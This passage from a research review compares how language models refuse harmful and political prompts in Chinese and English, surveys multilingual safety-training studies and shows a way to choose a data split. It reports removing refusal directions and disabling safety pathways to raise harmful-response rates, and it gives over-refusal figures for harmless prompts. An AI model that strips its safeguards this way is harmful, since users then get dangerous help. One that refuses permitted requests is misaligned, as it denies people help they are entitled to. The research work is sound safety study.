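| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

The two Qwen3.5 models are the exceptions, because they gave slanted answers in both languages.

The English and Chinese question sets don't match. Each of the eight topics had four English versions, from neutral to provocative, but only the two most strongly worded had Chinese versions. If all four of Qwen3-8B's English refusals were to strongly worded questions, its refusal rate on comparable prompts would be 25 percent in both languages. The mismatch doesn't explain GLM-Z1's difference between languages, since it refused nothing in English. But the Chinese set had no neutral questions, so GLM-Z1 may be reacting to the wording as much as to the topic.

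The numbers are also very small. Three refusals in Chinese and none on the 16 comparable English questions give p = 0.25 on an exact paired test. Another table in the same paper lists four Chinese refusals, which gives p ≈ 0.13. The pattern across models is more convincing. Six models refused nothing in English. In Chinese, four of them refused 11 of 64 prompts in total, while the two Qwen3.5 models again refused none. That is hard to attribute to chance, even though all six got the same questions.

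Microsoft's Phi-4 is one of the four models that refused only in Chinese, so political training by a Chinese developer can't be the whole explanation. Frank argues that Phi-4 reacts to provocation, since it refused only strongly worded questions, while Chinese models refuse certain topics however politely the user asks. The Chinese prompts can't test this, because all of them were strongly worded.

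Frank's own survey of 46 models shows how misleading small samples can be. It compared refusals of sensitive Chinese topics with refusals of similar Western ones. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the gap was 88 percentage points with eight prompts per condition and 9 points with 32. Baidu's Ernie went from refusing the Western topics more often, by 50 points, to refusing the Chinese ones more often, by 74.

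### Do the two findings conflict?

The PolyRefuse and Frank results can both be true because they concern different prompts. PolyRefuse consists of requests for harmful help, while Frank's questions are about politics. A model could use much the same mechanism to refuse a fraud request in either language and have a separate, learned policy for politics that applies mainly in Chinese. This is plausible because Chinese regulation applies to services for the mainland public.

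Measurements inside the models give this reading some support. Frank compared the direction for political prompts with the direction for harmful requests and found a cosine close to 0 in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Yi. Refusal directions differ even within a single kind of test. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. These are lower than the 0.90 between English and Indian languages, which suggests that what a model refuses can change the direction more than the language of the request does. The comparison is rough because the models were different.

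Zhipu's GLM-4 is harder to interpret. Its political and harmful directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 in the early layers when Frank used a narrow set of political questions, but 0.16 with a broader set. Estimates from few prompts are even less reliable. Yi's cosine appeared to be 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but was 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, and PolyRefuse meets this with 128 prompts of each kind. The paper doesn't report this cosine for GLM-Z1, the model with the most striking language gap.

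### What would count against this reading?

A single mechanism could also produce the political gap. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 5 along one refusal direction, and a question about Tiananmen scores 4 in English and 6 in Chinese. The model would answer in English and refuse in Chinese without any separate policy for politics. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that, in languages with little training text, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, but too low to trigger refusal reliably. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by computing the political and harmful directions from Chinese prompts alone. If the directions were nearly parallel in Chinese but perpendicular in English, the case for a separate political policy would be much weaker.

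There is some evidence that the two kinds of refusal interact. Frank reports that, in Qwen3-8B, suppressing the direction for harmful requests also removed political censorship, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The evidence is mixed, since reviewers still classed 35 percent of the answers in that experiment as refusals. But the result illustrates a limit of linear methods. Cosine similarity compares two directions at one point in the network, so it can't show how later components might combine them. Probes have a related weakness, because they can find information in the activations that the model never uses.

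This reading would also be wrong if models recognized political sensitivity better in one language than in the other. Frank's main probe tests hold out topics but not languages. If only the choice of response differs between languages, a probe trained on English political questions should also work on Chinese ones. If it didn't, the gap might begin with recognition.

The part of this interpretation about harmful requests also has a problem. DeepSeek-R1's 40-point gap between English and Chinese on CNSafe extended to non-political categories, so a separate policy for politics can't explain it. Either the refusal direction in the full-size R1 is less consistent across languages than in the small models, or a shared direction isn't enough to make a model refuse equally often in both languages. The second seems more likely, because Qwen2.5-7B also refuses harmful requests less often in Chinese,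 even though its English and Chinese refusal directions are nearly parallel. Only experiments that control the language of the safety training could show where the difference comes from.

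## How much safety data does each language need?

No published experiment seems to vary the shares of Chinese and English in a model's safety data and then test both languages. Related experiments suggest that English safety data alone makes a model much safer in other languages, though not reliably, and that adding examples in those languages usually helps. Chinese probably needs less safety data of its own than languages with little training text. Extra safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

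### Ways to run the experiment

A clean experiment would start with a model that hasn't learned to refuse. Researchers would train several copies of it, each on the same number of safety examples but in a different mix of languages. They would train another copy on ordinary examples to show the effect of general training alone, then test all the copies on the same prompts in Chinese and English.

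| Safety data | What the test could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Whether refusals carry over from English to Chinese | No evidence about the opposite direction |
| Chinese only | Whether refusals carry over from Chinese to English | No evidence about the opposite direction |
| English plus Chinese translations | Whether the same examples in Chinese close the remaining gap | Translations lack local slang and local crimes |
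| Native examples in fixed shares, such as 25, 50 and 75 percent Chinese | How much Chinese data is enough | The two languages' examples may cover different harms |

Experiments that test how much safety data each language needs have to keep the total amount of data fixed. If a developer adds 10,000 Chinese examples to 10,000 English ones and the model gets safer in Chinese, the cause could be the language of the new examples or just the doubling of the data.

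### Does English-only training protect other languages?

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English examples alone also made models less toxic in other languages. The effect could be predicted from bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly. A developer could run that check on Chinese and English before training anything. But the study covered only languages with a fair amount of training text, and reducing toxic language is a different problem from handling requests for help with a crime.

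Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusals directly. They used DPO to retrain versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction had been removed, along with most of their refusals. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 14 categories of harm in 12 European languages. Each example has a harmful request, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The table gives the average harmful-response rate over all 12 languages, with 1,400 test prompts in each.

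| Languages in the safety data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| All 12 in equal shares | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% |

English-only training of the 70B model lowered the rate to 0.05 percent in English and 0.21 percent in Spanish, but left it at 13.5 percent in Slovak and 19.8 percent in Slovenian. Meta's original model had a rate of 7.4 percent in Slovenian. Since the categories of harm were the same in every language, unfamiliar topics can't explain the differences between languages.

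The balanced set's advantage might come partly from its size, because it was 12 times as large as the English one. With the 8B model, English-only training beat the balanced mix, but the resulting model often replied in the wrong language. The share of answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language lowers the harmful-response rate but is little use to someone who can't read it.

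Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, and conclude that safety transfers better between related languages. After training in Spanish, the harmful-response rate was 1.9 percent in Portuguese and 23.8 percent in Latvian. But the model trained in French did worst in Italian, a closely related language, at 13.4 percent. English was the best single training language, with a rate of at most 6.2 percent in any of the 12 languages. Having abundant pretraining text in the training language may therefore matter at least as much as how closely the languages are related, which would favor Chinese and English.

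Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Training in English left a rate of 6.2 percent in Latvian, while training in Latvian left a rate of 35 percent in English. Good transfer from English to Chinese therefore wouldn't show that a developer with mostly Chinese safety data can neglect English. DeepSeek-R1's 40-point gap on CNSafe is consistent with poor transfer from Chinese to English, although its cause is unknown.

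### Training the pathways that languages share

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to find the parts of a model that carry refusals from one language to another. They call English the "high-resource" language and put Chinese in the other group, alongside Nepali and Swahili, so their "high-resource only" training means English only. The method has four steps:

1. For each language, collect 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers. Score how much each neuron contributes to the answers, keep the top 3 percent in each layer, and drop those that also rank highly on ordinary prompts.
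2. Link neurons in neighboring layers. Two neurons form a link if they fire together more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. They also form a link if resetting one to its usual level on ordinary prompts clearly changes the other. The links make up that language's safety pathway.
3. Compare each pathway with the English one. The links that appear in both are the shared pathway.
4. Translate the English prompts and refusals into the other languages and train on all of them, but update only the parameters on the English pathway, which are less than 1 percent of the model.

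The team disabled the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B to test whether they matter. The harmful-response rate on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful instructions, rose from 32.5 to 91.7 percent, while disabling the same number of random links barely changed the rate. Disabling the whole pathway, including the shared part, raised the rate to only 82.7 percent, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

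The team then compared English-only training with training on English plus translations. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, an earlier paper with two of the same authors, made a similar comparison by updating individual neurons. These are average harmful-response rates, in percent, on AdvBench-x and on MultiJail, another translated set:

| Study | Model | Test | Before | English only | English plus other languages |
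|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 3.80 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 12.32 | 3.87 | 2.29 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 22.79 | 5.88 | 1.82 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 15.17 | 23.39 | 8.29 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 7.77 | 42.88 | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 10.93 | 23.49 | 1.59 |
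| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 15.60 | 12.20 | 1.13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 19.86 | 21.72 | 8.75 |

Adding other languages gave the lowest rate in every row. Miao and colleagues argue that English examples contain useful safety knowledge, but that harmful prompts in other languages don't reliably reach the pathway that triggers a refusal, and that examples in those languages teach the model to send them there. But translation also multiplied the number of examples, so the comparison has the same problem with volume as RefusEU.

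English-only training had inconsistent effects. It cut Gemma's rate on AdvBench-x to 1.16 percent in one study and raised it to 42.88 percent in the other, apparently because the teams updated different parts of the model. Its effect on Qwen3-8B is also uncertain, because Miao and colleagues give the model's original MultiJail rate as 15.17 percent in one table and 28.11 percent in another. Both tables give 8.29 percent after training. Compared with the higher original rate, English-only training made the model slightly safer.

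### Why a little Chinese data might be enough

Miao and colleagues explain the value of a second language with a short calculation. Let g_en and g_zh be the gradients, which list how the training error on English and Chinese safety examples responds to each parameter on the shared pathway. If Chinese examples have weight α relative to English ones, a training step of size η changes the parameters by −η(g_en + α × g_zh). For small steps, the Chinese error then changes by about

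−η × (g_zh · g_en + α × |g_zh|²)

The first term in the brackets measures how similar the changes needed for the two languages are. The second is the direct effect of the Chinese examples, which always reduces the Chinese error.

An invented model with two parameters has g_en = (3, 1). If g_zh = (2, 1), the first term is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, so English examples alone lower the Chinese error by 7η. If g_zh = (−1, 2), the first term is −1, so English examples alone raise the Chinese error by η. In this case the second term is 5α, so the Chinese error falls when α is above 0.2, which means more than one Chinese example for every five English ones.

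Real training takes many steps, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate the right share, but it shows why languages that use the shared pathway in similar ways need less data of their own. Miao and colleagues found some agreement between English and every other language they tested, and generally more for languages better covered in pretraining.

### Experiments with Chinese and with Qwen models

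On MultiJail, the original Gemma gave harmful responses to 30 of 315 prompts in Chinese and eight in English. After training on English data plus translations, it gave five in Chinese and four in English. Training on mixed data can evidently close most of a Chinese-English gap, at least on translated prompts. Miao and colleagues don't report the English-only results by language, so it is unknown how much the Chinese examples contributed.

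One way to find out how much safety data Chinese needs would be to leave it out of the safety training mix and test the model in Chinese anyway. Researchers have done this with five other languages. With Korean left out, Gemma's MultiJail rate in Korean still fell from 10.2 to 1.9 percent. Chinese would probably benefit too, since it has more pretraining text than Korean.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* gives similar evidence for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it in languages absent from the training set. The MultiJail rate fell from 14.0 to 6.0 percent in Italian and from 13.3 to 5.7 percent in Korean, but in Swahili it stayed at about 95 percent.

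In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) provide the most direct evidence on Chinese. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on the same 60,000 ordinary examples, split equally among six languages including Chinese and English. They also trained one copy on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 more ordinary examples.

The copies with and without safety training both answered harmless prompts that look dangerous, and a language model judged which answer was more helpful. Yoon and colleagues call the share of comparisons won by the copy without safety training the "Safety Cost", so 50 percent is a tie. It was 57.9 percent in English and 41.5 percent in Chinese. The English safety data made the model less helpful on these prompts in English but not in Chinese, and the team infers that the safety behavior was less active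 in Chinese.

Yoon and colleagues also compared Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with a version that had its refusal direction removed. The resulting loss was similar in English (57.4 percent) and Chinese (55.6 percent), but 10 to 13 points smaller than in English for Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They attribute the similar English and Chinese results to heavy safety training in Chinese. This is plausible, but Alibaba doesn't disclose which languages its safety data covers.

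The evidence is indirect because the team measured how helpful the two trained copies were, not how often they gave harmful responses. A Chinese score below 50 could also mean that the English safety data, which included examples about when not to refuse, improved the Chinese answers. A separate table for Qwen3-32B, apparently from its reasoning mode, shows the opposite order, with an average cost of 47.5 percent in Chinese and 41.3 percent in English.

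None of these studies trained a model on Chinese safety data alone, so the direction that matters most to a Chinese developer remains untested.

### Why results for low-resource languages may not apply

Much of the alarm about multilingual safety comes from languages that models handle poorly. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 96 percent of harmful prompts in English and 25 percent in Somali, a drop of 71 points. Aziz and colleagues tested the same model on other prompts and found that its refusal rate was only about 8 points lower in Chinese than in English.

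A model pretrained on little Somali text may misread a request in Somali, or understand it without connecting it to its safety training. Bilingual models are already fluent in Chinese, so more Chinese examples can't improve their basic comprehension, and their refusal directions in Chinese and English are already nearly parallel. A model that starts with a small gap between languages also has less room to improve.

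The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because a developer who sees good transfer on translated prompts may conclude that Chinese needs no data of its own. Zhang and colleagues defend their translated data by arguing that weapons, self-harm and extreme violence mean much the same everywhere. That argument doesn't apply to fraud, where translated data misses the most.

### The price of more safety data

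Training on refusal examples can make a model more cautious about similar prompts, including safe ones. After Miao and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B refused 5.6 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, up from 1.6 percent. The team describes the new rate as comparable to the original model's, though it is more than three times as high. Refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama, so the side effects of the same training can vary by model.

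Adding refusal examples makes little sense for a model that rarely gives harmful answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in 44 languages. The model gave harmful responses to only 0.3 percent of the translated harmful prompts but refused 17 percent of the matched harmless ones. The true over-refusal rate is probably lower, because human raters agreed that only 65 percent of the prompts they checked were harmless.

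Over-refusal also differs between languages, and Chinese can have more or less of it than other languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 2 models generally refused more harmless prompts in Chinese and Japanese than in Italian and French. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models, including two Qwen models, were asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate, refusals were consistently rare in Chinese and much more common in Spanish.

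Counting refusals misses part of the lost helpfulness. Yoon and colleagues found that refusals explained little of it on XSTest and on the easier prompts of a similar set. The models answered, but with less detail and fewer usable steps. With Qwen2.5-72B, the loss was 5.6 points larger in Chinese than in English on harmless prompts that look dangerous, but 7.1 points larger on ordinary prompts, so safety training may not be the cause in Chinese. Removing the refusal direction could have affected the two languages differently.

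### How a developer could choose a split

A developer can't take the right split from these experiments, but can find one by testing its own model in both languages:

1. **Write paired prompts.** Native speakers of each language write half of the requests, and native speakers of the other language adapt them, keeping the goal and replacing foreign details with local ones. Templates make this cheaper. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the developers replaced the harmful words in a prompt with labelled gaps, translated the rest and filled the gaps again. For example, "Write a message persuading my neighbor to send me ___" is harmful with "her bank password" and harmless with "her soup recipe". The harmless version then serves as the over-refusal test.
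2. **Find the disagreements.** The developer runs every prompt in both languages, repeats some runs to measure ordinary variation, and sorts the disagreements by type of harm. Political questions need a separate count, because the developer may want different answers there.
3. **Add data where the model fails.** Suppose that, of 300 fraud pairs, 24 get a harmful answer only in Chinese, 3 only in English and 6 in both. The 24 call for more Chinese fraud examples. For the 6, the developer could add examples in one language and see whether the other improves, which would also measure transfer in its own model.
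4. **Retest on new pairs.** The prompts that guided the choice of data can't also show that it worked. Small batches help too, since the developer can stop when the gap is no larger than the variation between runs.
5. **Recheck the harmless prompts in both languages.** If refusals rise in Chinese, the developer can add harmless Chinese requests with full answers. It should also compare the new answers with the previous version's, to catch those that have become vaguer without turning into refusals.

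The right ratio of safety data between the two languages may vary by topic. For weapons, a few examples in either language may be enough for both, while fraud may need a large set written natively in each.
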